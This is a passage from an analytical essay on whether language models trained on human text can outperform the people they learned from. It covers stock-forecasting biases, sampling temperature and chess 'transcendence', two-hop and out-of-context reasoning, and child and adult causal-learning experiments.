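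Both the people and GPT-4o tended to favor shares that had recently gone up. Those shares tended to fall back, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed. In another test, GPT-4o was too optimistic when forecasting a share's next monthly return from ten years of past ones. Its forecasts averaged 2.0 percent, while past returns averaged 1.38 percent and actual returns the next month averaged 1.12 percent. The ranges it gave as 80 percent likely to contain the actual return contained it only 69 percent of the time. A range taken directly from each share's past returns would have contained it 78 percent of the time.

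Models from other companies had similar tendencies. Forecasts of the market as a whole by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave most of this error in place.

All this looks like the copying that happens to learner B, but GPT-4o may instead have a general habit of continuing trends. It extrapolated just as much when Chen and colleagues relabeled the returns as changes in a company's cash flow. It also differed from the people in that it gave more weight to recent gains, while they gave more weight to losses than to gains.

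GPT-4o's training text almost certainly also included the right answer, since researchers have written about short-term reversals for decades, but the model still forecast that recent returns would continue. This tendency shrank by about 30 percent when Chen and colleagues had the model first consider a well-known paper on investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions. So GPT-4o had learned some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when simply asked for a forecast. Newer models may have less of this bias.

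Forecasting from news has been more successful, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models predicted daily returns from headlines. But the models' training text may have included the outcomes. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company in the news on July 28 whose share price had risen by 318 percent, according to a report the next day. A model trained on the second report may classify the first headline as good news because it has memorized the result. The paper's test estimates how likely a text is to have been in the model's training data. If the model's forecasts are accurate only for texts that were probably in that data, it is likely recalling outcomes rather than predicting them.

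Hiding the company's name is often not enough. *The Illusion of Foresight*, by the finance writer Larry Swedroe, summarizes research in which language models frequently worked out what the researchers had hidden. For events after the end of their training data, the models had no reliable advantage over traditional forecasting methods. Chen and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem, because a column of returns is harder to recognize than a news story, and because they also ran simulated contests with returns from after GPT-4o's launch. Their model also did badly, when it should have done well if it remembered the outcomes.

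The probabilities behind a model's forecasts can still indicate how far to trust them. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) examined the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers when it classified news as good or bad for a share. The answers were more accurate when the model was more confident, meaning that its probabilities were more concentrated. A portfolio based on the confident answers had a Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, about 20 percent higher than one based on all the answers. More confident answers were also more accurate in the neuroscience test described earlier.

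Some investors avoid asking language models for forecasts. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes investment firms that use the models to read, flag and summarize documents but leave trading decisions to people. It recommends asking about properties of the text itself, such as how much a manager hedged on an earnings call in 2019, because the answer does not depend on what the share price did next. This is sensible, but Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) found in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* that telling a model its output will be used to predict returns biases the output. An investor who wants a neutral reading should therefore not mention that purpose.

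More elaborate requests don't guarantee good advice either. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity a simple question, a structured one and a request for step-by-step reasoning. The models repeatedly showed financial misconceptions, relied on outdated information and carried errors from one step to the next.

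Asking for advice in the manner of Warren Buffett may produce somebody else's ideas in Buffett's style. *A Blacker Black Box* (2025), a reply to Levine, points out that the training data may include horoscopes and the blogs of amateur day traders as well as Buffett's letters. Since nobody knows which analysts the learner is copying, their shared biases are also unknown. Some of the biases may also come from later training.

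### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models' memory of share prices spoils many forecasting studies, but it is also evidence that the models are not in the position of learner B, let alone C. A model can remember that a share rose by 318 percent only because its training text included the outcome. Company reports contain the inputs for a forecast, newspapers contain prices, and Buffett's letters explain how particular facts about a business led to a decision to buy.

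The forum comment *In what sense is predicting internet text “training LLMs on human thoughts”?* argues that text contains both the inputs and the outputs of human minds. It also argues that gaps in this record mostly don't matter, because a learner with enough data can fill them in, much as an image can be reconstructed from a small fraction of its pixels. That works for images because nearby pixels tend to be alike. But the record may contain nothing similar to a company's unpublished order book, so the argument holds only for gaps that can be inferred from other texts.

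Text can also present the outcome before the evidence. Each of A's examples pairs what people could have known beforehand with what happened afterward. A newspaper story is more likely to open with the fall in a share price and then explain it. Learning to predict that story teaches a model to find a plausible reason for a known result, and the reason is often another analyst's opinion. The company's figures may be in a different document, and pretraining does not pair the two. So a language model has some of A's data, but not arranged as it is in A's examples.

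The example also leaves out where analysts' forecasts come from. Real analysts have watched many shares rise and fall, and they learned their methods from people who had watched many more, so a forecast can be more useful to a learner than an outcome. In the example, the variance of an analyst's own noise is 9, and A would need about 11 outcomes per parameter to reduce its error to that level. Copying the forecast is therefore social distillation, and the learner also inherits any errors that the analysts' experience failed to correct.

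Analysts also learn from one another, so their errors are less independent than the example assumes. Suppose half of the variance in their individual noise is common to everyone who covers the same company, perhaps because they all read the same influential report. C only averages forecasts, so its expected squared error for that company then has a minimum of 8.5 (4 + 4.5) instead of 4. B learns from many companies at once, so it can get below 8.5 as long as the common errors are unrelated from one company to the next. But if all the analysts trained at the same few banks and picked up the same habits there, they share a bias that learning from more companies won't remove.

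Learning from outcomes works unusually poorly in the stock market, because traders remove predictable patterns by exploiting them. Suppose A discovers that shares of companies with falling debts gain an extra 2 percent over the next month. Once enough traders know this, they buy the shares immediately, which raises the price and eliminates the extra gain. The pattern A learned from its old data is now false. Trading on language models' readings of the news has also become less profitable as more investors have adopted the models.

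In most subjects, the facts don't change when people learn them. High blood ammonia is still a sign of liver disease now that doctors know to check for it. But traders have already acted on most of the easy predictions about shares, so what remains is largely noise. This is why the example uses a standard deviation of 10 points for the outcomes. If the outcomes were only as noisy as the analysts' forecasts, with a standard deviation of 3, A would be ahead of B from the start.

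Outside the stock market, how well people can learn from outcomes depends on the subject. Poisoning from manioc is too slow to give a cook much feedback, so she does better to copy her elders. Tests of a computer program give results within seconds and with almost no noise, so a learner can quickly find out where everyone it copied was wrong.

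## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

A model that learns only from human outputs can't run tests, but it can still do better than the people who produced them. Goldberg's formulas beat most of the psychologists they copied because they removed noise from the psychologists' judgments. Removing noise is the first of five ways in which Cunningham thinks an imitator can outperform the people it copies. The others are specialization, interpolation, better prior assumptions and tacit knowledge. Removing noise and specializing make better use of what people already know, while the other three could in principle produce answers that nobody had.

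### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Noise is the easiest to demonstrate. At a fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1 percent of the actual weight of 1,198. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd, which exceeds that of any one member. A commenter replied that this shows only that a model *might* exceed people, because most of their errors could come from shared bias. Galton's example is a favorable case because the fairgoers knew about oxen.

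Specialization works because people tend to write about what they know. Fish biologists write much of the text about fish, and Ukrainians write much of the text about Ukraine, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like an expert on both. But this depends on who writes the text. Astrologers write most of the text about astrology, and Cunningham noted in 2023 that GPT-4 would matter-of-factly list the traits of people born under Virgo.

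Interpolation means filling in the gaps between what different people have seen. In this retelling of an algebraic example from Cunningham, a machine has three switches. Each switch adds a fixed number to a display when it is up and subtracts the same number when it is down. With all three up, the display reads 9. Ann puts only the second switch down and gets 3. Bob puts only the third switch down and gets 7. Neither has tried putting both down or knows enough to predict the result. But a model that learns from both their results can work out that putting the second switch down lowers the reading by 6 and putting the third down lowers it by 2, so with both down the display will read 1.

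This works only if the model assumes, correctly, that the effects add together. It also helps that Ann and Bob wrote down only what they saw. Ann knows that the numbers for the first and third switches sum to 6. If she assumes they are 3 each, she will guess that the display reads −3 with both switches down. By the same reasoning, Bob will guess −1. Cunningham suspects that if people filled their notebooks with guesses like these, a model would learn the average, which here is −2. Real text contains plenty of both observations and guesses.

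His real examples of interpolation are weaker. Language models could write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which he thought arguably no person could do. GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only about 0.02 percent of its training text was in Catalan. He inferred that it could answer some questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knew. He admitted he had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

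A model with better prior assumptions than the people it learned from can find a pattern in their observations that they missed, such as one that predicts where Venus will be.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people can use but can't state, as when they recognize a persuasive advertisement but can't write one. Suppose a model has learned to predict their reactions exactly, and an advertisement involves 20 choices with two options each. A computer could then score all 1,048,576 possible advertisements and keep the best. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. He doubts the comparison was fair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. The result also depended on ratings, so it isn't evidence about pretraining alone.

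### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Whether a model is superhuman depends on which humans it has to beat, and Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each estimate two numbers, one medical and one legal. The doctor's estimates are too high, by 1 for the medical number and 6 for the legal one. The lawyer's are too low, by 5 for the medical number and 2 for the legal one. The table shows the average squared error a model would have to match or beat to reach each grade.

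| Grade | Standard the model has to meet | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | 16.5 |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | 4 |
| Strong | The best person overall | 14.5 |
| Super-strong | Whoever is best on each question | 2.5 |

The medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one here because the two people err in opposite directions. If the lawyer were nearly perfect on both questions, the strong grade would be harder to reach.

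Cunningham argues that a model can easily reach the first three grades by removing noise and combining expertise, but he thinks the super-strong grade requires interpolation, better prior assumptions or tacit knowledge. He is right about specialization, because a model that answers medical questions like the doctor and legal ones like the lawyer can only tie with whoever is best on each. Removing noise is strictly an exception, since an average can beat every estimate that went into it. If one person's estimate is 3 too high and another's is 2 too low, their average is only 0.5 too high. But in a large crowd somebody will be almost exactly right by luck. At least one of the 787 people at the fair very probably came closer than the median, which missed by 9 pounds.

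### Why temperature matters

Chess moves cannot be averaged the way guesses of an ox's weight can. A model trained on chess games gives each possible move a probability, and the software then picks one. If it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, the model will make the players' mistakes as often as they did.

The alternative is to lower the sampling temperature. The software divides the network's scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 makes the model choose its most probable move almost every time.

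Suppose chess experts choose the right move in some position 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong moves 10 percent of the time. A model that copies these frequencies is right 40 percent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the right move gets 0.16 and each wrong one gets 0.01. These add up to 0.22, so the right move's share is 0.16/0.22, or 73 percent. If the model always takes the most common move, it is right every time in this position.

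Now suppose that 55 percent of the experts make the same mistake, 40 percent choose the right move and the other 5 percent are divided equally among five other wrong moves. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse.

| Temperature | Right move when mistakes are scattered | Right move when 55% make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
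| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem about when a model outperforms every expert it learned from, which they call transcendence. They assume that all the experts answer the same questions equally often and that the model has unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the model learns exactly the average of the experts' probabilities. If one expert finds the best move 30 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the model finds it 40 percent of the time. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so at a temperature of 1 the model never beats the best expert, and the weaker form of the ceiling claim is true in this idealized case.

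Their next theorem shows how to overcome this obstacle. If always taking the learner's most probable answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. The theorem doesn't establish when the most probable answer will be good, which depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes.

The right answer can be the most common one without a majority, as 40 percent was enough in the first example, and even if no single expert usually chooses it. Suppose one player makes a bad rook move 60 percent of the time, another makes a bad bishop move 60 percent of the time, and both otherwise play the right move. Each player's most common move is wrong, but in an equal mixture of their games, the right move makes up 40 percent of the moves and each mistake 30 percent.

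A low temperature removes rare answers whether they are mistakes or discoveries. If only 5 percent of the doctors in the training text have noticed that a standard treatment does harm, the model will still recommend the treatment. In writing, the most common choice may not be the best. A commenter on the forum post about the ox mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible.

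### Chess players rated under 1,000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, another with a cap of 1,300 and a third with a cap of 1,500, about the average player's rating. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers never gave it the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three difficulty levels, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

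At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the model capped at 1,300 reached about 1,500. The researchers tried temperatures up to 1.5, but the models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures. So a model trained only on weak players' games played at an average level, without being rewarded for winning.

The researchers then took positions from 100 games played by the model capped at 1,000 and compared the moves it would make at different temperatures. It chose the move Stockfish ranked best 22.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 25.1 percent at 0.75 and 29.6 percent at 0.001. Its average chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate, rose only from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder,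 each in different positions.

The model trained on games capped at a 1,500 rating did no better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' choices were most varied in the games capped at 1,000 and least varied in those capped at 1,500. The researchers think a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Better players would then share more of their remaining errors, or would not know the better move.

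That is plausible, but three models are not much evidence. All three also reached about the same rating, so perhaps 1,500 was the limit for a network of that size trained only on written moves. Training a fourth model on games between much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

The basic effect occurs in more than one network design. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) say that Maia 1, an earlier chess model of a different type, inspired the work. Maia 1 learned from players rated between 1,100 and 1,200 but consistently plays at around 1,500. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but this doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text.

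### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

The first theorem assumes that everyone answers every question equally often. Real doctors write more about medicine than lawyers do, and this changes the result. Suppose doctors are right about medicine 90 percent of the time and about law 30 percent, and lawyers are the reverse. Each is right 60 percent of the time across both subjects. If each profession writes 80 percent of the text on its own subject, a model that just copies the frequencies of their answers is right 78 percent of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30), even without lowering the temperature. The model's accuracy falls to 60 percent if both professions write equally about each subject, and to 42 percent if each writes 80 percent of the text on the other's subject.

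In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this case and two others, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. These correspond roughly to Cunningham's noise, specialization and interpolation. The researchers took a network of real facts about people, places and occupations and replaced the names with invented ones, so that they could control exactly what each simulated expert knew. The experts wrote short paragraphs, some of them wrong, about this fictional world, and the researchers trained small language models on those paragraphs.

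In the denoising experiment, every expert wrote about everything but knew only some of the facts and believed a randomly chosen falsehood about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The large gain makes sense because about 20 experts agree on the true answer to any question, while the other 80 may be divided among dozens of false ones. Having more experts helped by spreading the errors more thinly.

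In the selection experiment, experts differed in what they knew. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied how closely experts stuck to the topics they knew. An expert who was right about 5 percent of the facts in a topic wrote down 5 percent of them at the strictest setting and 24 percent at the loosest setting tested. The model's accuracy improved as experts stuck more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1 percent of all the facts.

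A model may be able to learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models were trained on statements from several sources, some consistent with later examples and others contradicted by them. The models learned more from the reliable sources. This matters for the claim that a model can't outperform the people it learned from, because text often records both what people said and what happened afterward.

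### Putting two people's knowledge together

Selection can't help with a question that no expert can answer. In Abreu and colleagues' generalization experiment, one expert might know whom a fictional person married and another might know where the spouse was born, but no expert knew both. The researchers asked the model where the person's spouse was born, which they call a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps.

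The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 percent of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common birthplace, would have scored 20 percent. Even reaching 34 percent took 80,000 examples of two-hop facts that lay within one expert's knowledge, and accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added them. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37 percent. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

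Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught GPT-4o and three smaller models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. They could answer when the two facts had appeared in the same document. They could also often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

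So the failure partly reflects how the models learned the facts, and newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) asks questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. This limit applies to answers given without written reasoning, and the leading models of 2026 normally reason in writing before they answer.

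### Rules that nobody wrote down

A two-hop answer follows from two stated facts. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), which Demski cited against Benson-Tilsen, tested a harder kind of inference, in which the conclusion follows only from many examples together. In one task, the researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement gave the city's real name or its country. When later asked what City 50337 was, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average across five cities, including Paris. It could also choose the city's typical food from a list.

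The rules in the unnamed-function task that Demski described included dividing by 3 and rounding down. The model could often state even unusual rules, such as adding 883, but it struggled with more complicated functions. A third task used coin flips. It takes about 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time, so no single example could reveal the answer. The researchers could tell from the trained models' probabilities which coin each had been trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

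The models did this without writing out their reasoning and with none of the examples in the context window. GPT-3.5 did worse when the context window contained up to 200 of the examples. Treutlein and colleagues cautioned that the models were unreliable, that the hidden rules were simple, and that the researchers had built each set of examples around the rule. Ordinary text mixes such evidence with irrelevant documents, although they noted that its variety might also help.

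Later work made the ability look less mysterious. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments the extra training mostly adds one fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activity, whatever the prompt. This pushes the model toward a general concept, such as Paris, which would improve its predictions of distances and also make it more likely to answer questions about food with French dishes. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training only these added numbers and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

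This supports Benson-Tilsen's objection that the model attaches a new name to a concept it already has. But the objection applies better to narrow training on one subject than to pretraining, because a single fixed adjustment could hardly work for millions of unrelated subjects.

A model that knows a fact can't always draw inferences from it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives the example of a woman who grew up in France, attended French schools and writes books in French. A model can infer that her native language is French even if no text states it. But the paper finds that models can recall some facts without being able to draw inferences like this from them, and it calls these facts inert. Facts that do support inferences tend to be ones that can be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.

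### Old skill or new knowledge?

The chess model made better use of existing skill. Somebody in the training games had probably played the same moves it chose in common positions. The model capped at 1,000 outperformed every player it learned from overall, which meets Cunningham's strong grade, but nothing suggests that it outperformed the best player in each position. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The denoising and selection experiments with simulated experts have the same limit, since a model can at best match the expert who knows a given fact.

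This can still be very useful. A doctor who made only the mistakes most doctors share would be exceptional, and one who also had every specialist's knowledge would be better than any doctor so far.

The two-hop answers and the identity of City 50337 go further and meet the super-strong standard on those particular questions, because no source in the training data contained them. But a person with both facts about Russ and Hay could answer at once, and a person with a map and a list of distances could find Paris. The models reached new conclusions using concepts and methods that people already had. Abreu and colleagues' three categories leave out what they call "skill discovery", and none of these experiments required a model to invent a concept missing from its training text.

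## Whether a text-trained model can inherit knowledge as a person does

A Tukanoan girl learning to prepare manioc watches her mother's hands, feels how fine the pulp should be, and is corrected when she skips a washing. If somebody wrote the procedure down, a language model could learn the words. The argument that models could inherit most of their competence, as people do, holds only if learning the words is close enough to how the girl learns.

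A human learner has senses, a body, evolved learning abilities and a teacher who reacts to her mistakes. A model in pretraining has none of these, though its designers gave it a different kind of learning method. The inheritance argument requires only that the learner can make sense of what it receives, and what that takes depends on the knowledge. Learning to swim requires physical practice, for example, while learning the dates of the Roman emperors does not.

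The teacher is probably the easiest to replace. In pretraining, nobody responds to what the model does. Training on human ratings is more like teaching, because the rater judges the model's own answer. So if learners need correction from a teacher, that is a problem for training on text alone, but not for learning from human outputs in general.

### Concepts first, words later

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the important difference between children and language models is how they get their ideas. In his debate with Demski, he argued that children develop the concept of a chair largely on their own rather than copying it from adults, then attach the word "chair" to it. He calls this gaining an idea "originarily", and the idea doesn't have to be new to humanity. A toddler who works out for herself that a hidden toy still exists has gained that idea originarily. Benson-Tilsen thinks that language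 models don't learn this way, and that people who ask whether artificial general intelligence is near are really asking about this ability.

If he is right, the claim that adults learned most of their abilities from others covers recipes and theorems but omits the ideas of an object, a cause or a container, which a person needs to follow a recipe. For example, an instruction to strain the grated root is useless to someone who doesn't know that liquid runs through holes.

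Intelligence may require both years of instruction and the right kind of brain. The usual reply, that a brain accomplishes little without instruction, is therefore probably true but doesn't answer the objection. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in their own homes, and the animals did not learn to talk despite years of human company, so instruction doesn't accomplish much without the right kind of brain.

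A better reply is that a model may also form its own concepts. Training adjusts the network to predict the words around "chair", and the network develops some internal pattern that helps, without anyone programming in a definition. The model that identified City 50337 may only have attached a new name to its concept of Paris, but it must have formed that concept during its earlier training. Because it learned from sentences about Paris rather than from walking around the city, its concept may differ from a resident's. Researchers can test how much it differs and whether that matters.

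### Stored intellect

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that people who ask how intelligent these models are misunderstand what they are. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what thousands of producers and buyers know, although none of them understands the whole economy. A language model similarly summarizes what millions of people have written. Someone who uses one to write a job application is really dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it learned from.

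On this view, cultural technologies pass on knowledge that people first had to produce. People perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas when the evidence changes and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that AI systems are still very far from having these abilities, and that making language models larger won't provide them. They see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't develop such abilities one day.

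The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, explains the view further in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in habits, symbols and rules and can hand down. The alphabet took several acts of intelligence to invent, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily. Shalizi thinks language models provide stored intellect and not live intelligence.

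Shalizi (2026) gave a short version of his argument in a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines what people have written using formulas, such as the standard plot of a story or the standard layout of a scientific paper. Much of human culture is formulaic too, which he thinks is fine. Because formulas are traditions, he concludes that generative AI is mechanized tradition.

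In a fuller text of the talk, reposted by the economist Brad DeLong, Shalizi says that these systems may pick up the outward forms of a tradition without its inner structure. He isn't sure how much this matters, since some traditions may consist only of outward forms. Manioc preparation is a good candidate, since the cooks often can't explain the steps.

This view shares more with the inheritance argument than its supporters' tone suggests. If most of a surgeon's competence is stored intellect, then a machine that holds all of medicine's stored intellect has much of what makes the surgeon competent. But the view's supporters deny that such a machine could learn and discover as people do.

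The case for that denial is weaker. Shalizi notes that pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text, and says that such models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems". But fitting a distribution can require reasoning, as it did for the models that had to infer a program's hidden digits. Reinforcement learning on checked results doesn't train a model to match the distribution of human text. Shalizi mentions in a footnote that developers can train a model toward a different distribution, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. GPT-6 Astra's contribution to the prime gaps result is hard to describe as retrieval.

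Farrell and colleagues also expect that large models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see, which a library catalog cannot do. DeLong adds that the hardest part of a problem is often choosing which earlier thinker to follow, and that models have an advantage because they can try following so many of them.

The view makes a useful prediction about where models should fail. *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi (Knight First Amendment Institute), points out that a statistical model fitted for good average performance does better in common situations by doing worse in rare ones. Such a model should therefore do worst in really new situations, and its output may not show that it is unreliable there.

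### Drawing a circle with a teapot

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes a test of this in which children and models had to find new uses for familiar objects when the usual tool was missing. In one problem, they had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The right answer is to trace around the teapot. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here. In a separate task, the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

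The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The table shows the percentage of expected answers.

| | Goes with the usual tool | Could replace the usual tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

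Random guessing would score 33 percent. The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, scored far lower on replacements because it kept choosing the associated object, as we would expect from a system that mostly tracks which words go together.

GPT-4 fits that account less well. It clearly trailed the adults, but its gap of about 9 points behind the children could be due to chance, since the standard errors were 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children. GPT-4 had also learned from images and human ratings, and Yiu and colleagues could not tell which of these, if either, explained its lead over the other models. The experiment therefore does not cleanly measure what text alone can teach.

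*CreativityBench* (2026) is a newer and harder test of the same ability. It tested ten recent models on unusual uses of objects, drawing on a database of about 4,000 objects with more than 150,000 notes on their parts, properties and uses. The models could often pick a plausible object, but they frequently failed to identify which part to use or the physical mechanism involved. In the compass problem, that would be like choosing the teapot without mentioning its round bottom. Yiu and colleagues asked only for the object, so their scores may overstate how well the models, and perhaps the children, understood the solution.

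### Finding out what starts the machine

The other experiment used a machine called a blicket detector, which lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs two together. The machine and the word are invented, so nobody can identify the blickets by remembering how such machines work. Four-year-olds who were free to play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets.

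Yiu and colleagues then described the children's tests in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models failed to infer the machine's rule, although the paper gives no scores. Two reinforcement learning programs also struggled, even after practicing on every possible kind of rule, which suggests that simply replacing text with trial and error would not solve the problem.

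The results have changed a lot since then. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six models from 2025 chose their own tests on a similar machine. Two of the four objects mattered, and a solver had to say which two, and whether either was enough or the machine needed both. There were 32 possible answers, one for each combination of a set of objects and a rule.

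| | Solved when either object is enough | Solved when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

The second rule is harder because a successful test proves less. If the machine starts when objects A and B are on it, a solver still can't tell whether A alone would have started it.

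GPT-5 did better than the full group of adults under both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top human participants, but they defined those participants as people with a perfect score, which no model could beat. When the machine needed both objects, GPT-5's successful attempts took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the top participants.

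This is good evidence against the claim that language models can't find causes by experiment, but it is limited evidence about what training on text can do. GPT-5 had been through all three kinds of training, and the gap between DeepSeek's two models suggests that training a model to reason makes a big difference. Psychologists have also published many papers about blicket detectors, and some of the models in the 2023 study cited them in their answers. GPT-5 had probably already learned that such machines sometimes need two objects, which a four-year-old has to find out, though it still had to work out which two.

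The rerun did not include children, who may be a tougher comparison than adults. In earlier studies where people only watched the machine, adults tended to assume that one object was enough to activate it, while young children were readier to accept that it might take two. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models made the adults' mistake. Adults wrote nearly all the text that the models learned from, so the models may have inherited this bias from them, though the two-object rule could also be harder for any learner.

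Samiei and colleagues also tested how much it helps people to choose their own experiments. One group chose their own tests, and each person in a second group watched the tests of someone in the first, so both had the same evidence. When the machine needed both objects, 69 percent of the first group identified the right ones, compared with 45 percent of the second. People in a third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12 percent of them succeeded.

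A model in pretraining is in roughly the same position as the people who only watched, because it reads about experiments that others chose. Sutton is right that acting helps, at least for people. But nearly half of those who only watched still found the answer, so choosing the experiments isn't necessary.

### What blind people know about color

Like a person blind from birth, a model trained only on text has been given descriptions of colors but has never seen one. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, reports that people blind from birth can tell that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what gives things their colors. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse," almost identically.

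Blind and sighted people's knowledge differs in the details. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked bears and cows below elephants and rhinos in size, but only the sighted people judged a bear to be bigger than a cow. In another study, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to group them. Animals seem especially hard. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports the largest differences for animals, and in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people agreed least about which birds are alike.

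Language could easily convey that bears are larger than cows, but people probably don't often mention it, because anyone who can see already knows. Nobody is going to compare aloud all of the nearly half a million pairs among 1,000 animals, but a learner who has read the animals' weights can make every comparison. A model has read far more zoology than most people ever hear, so it may not have the gaps in knowledge that a blind person has.

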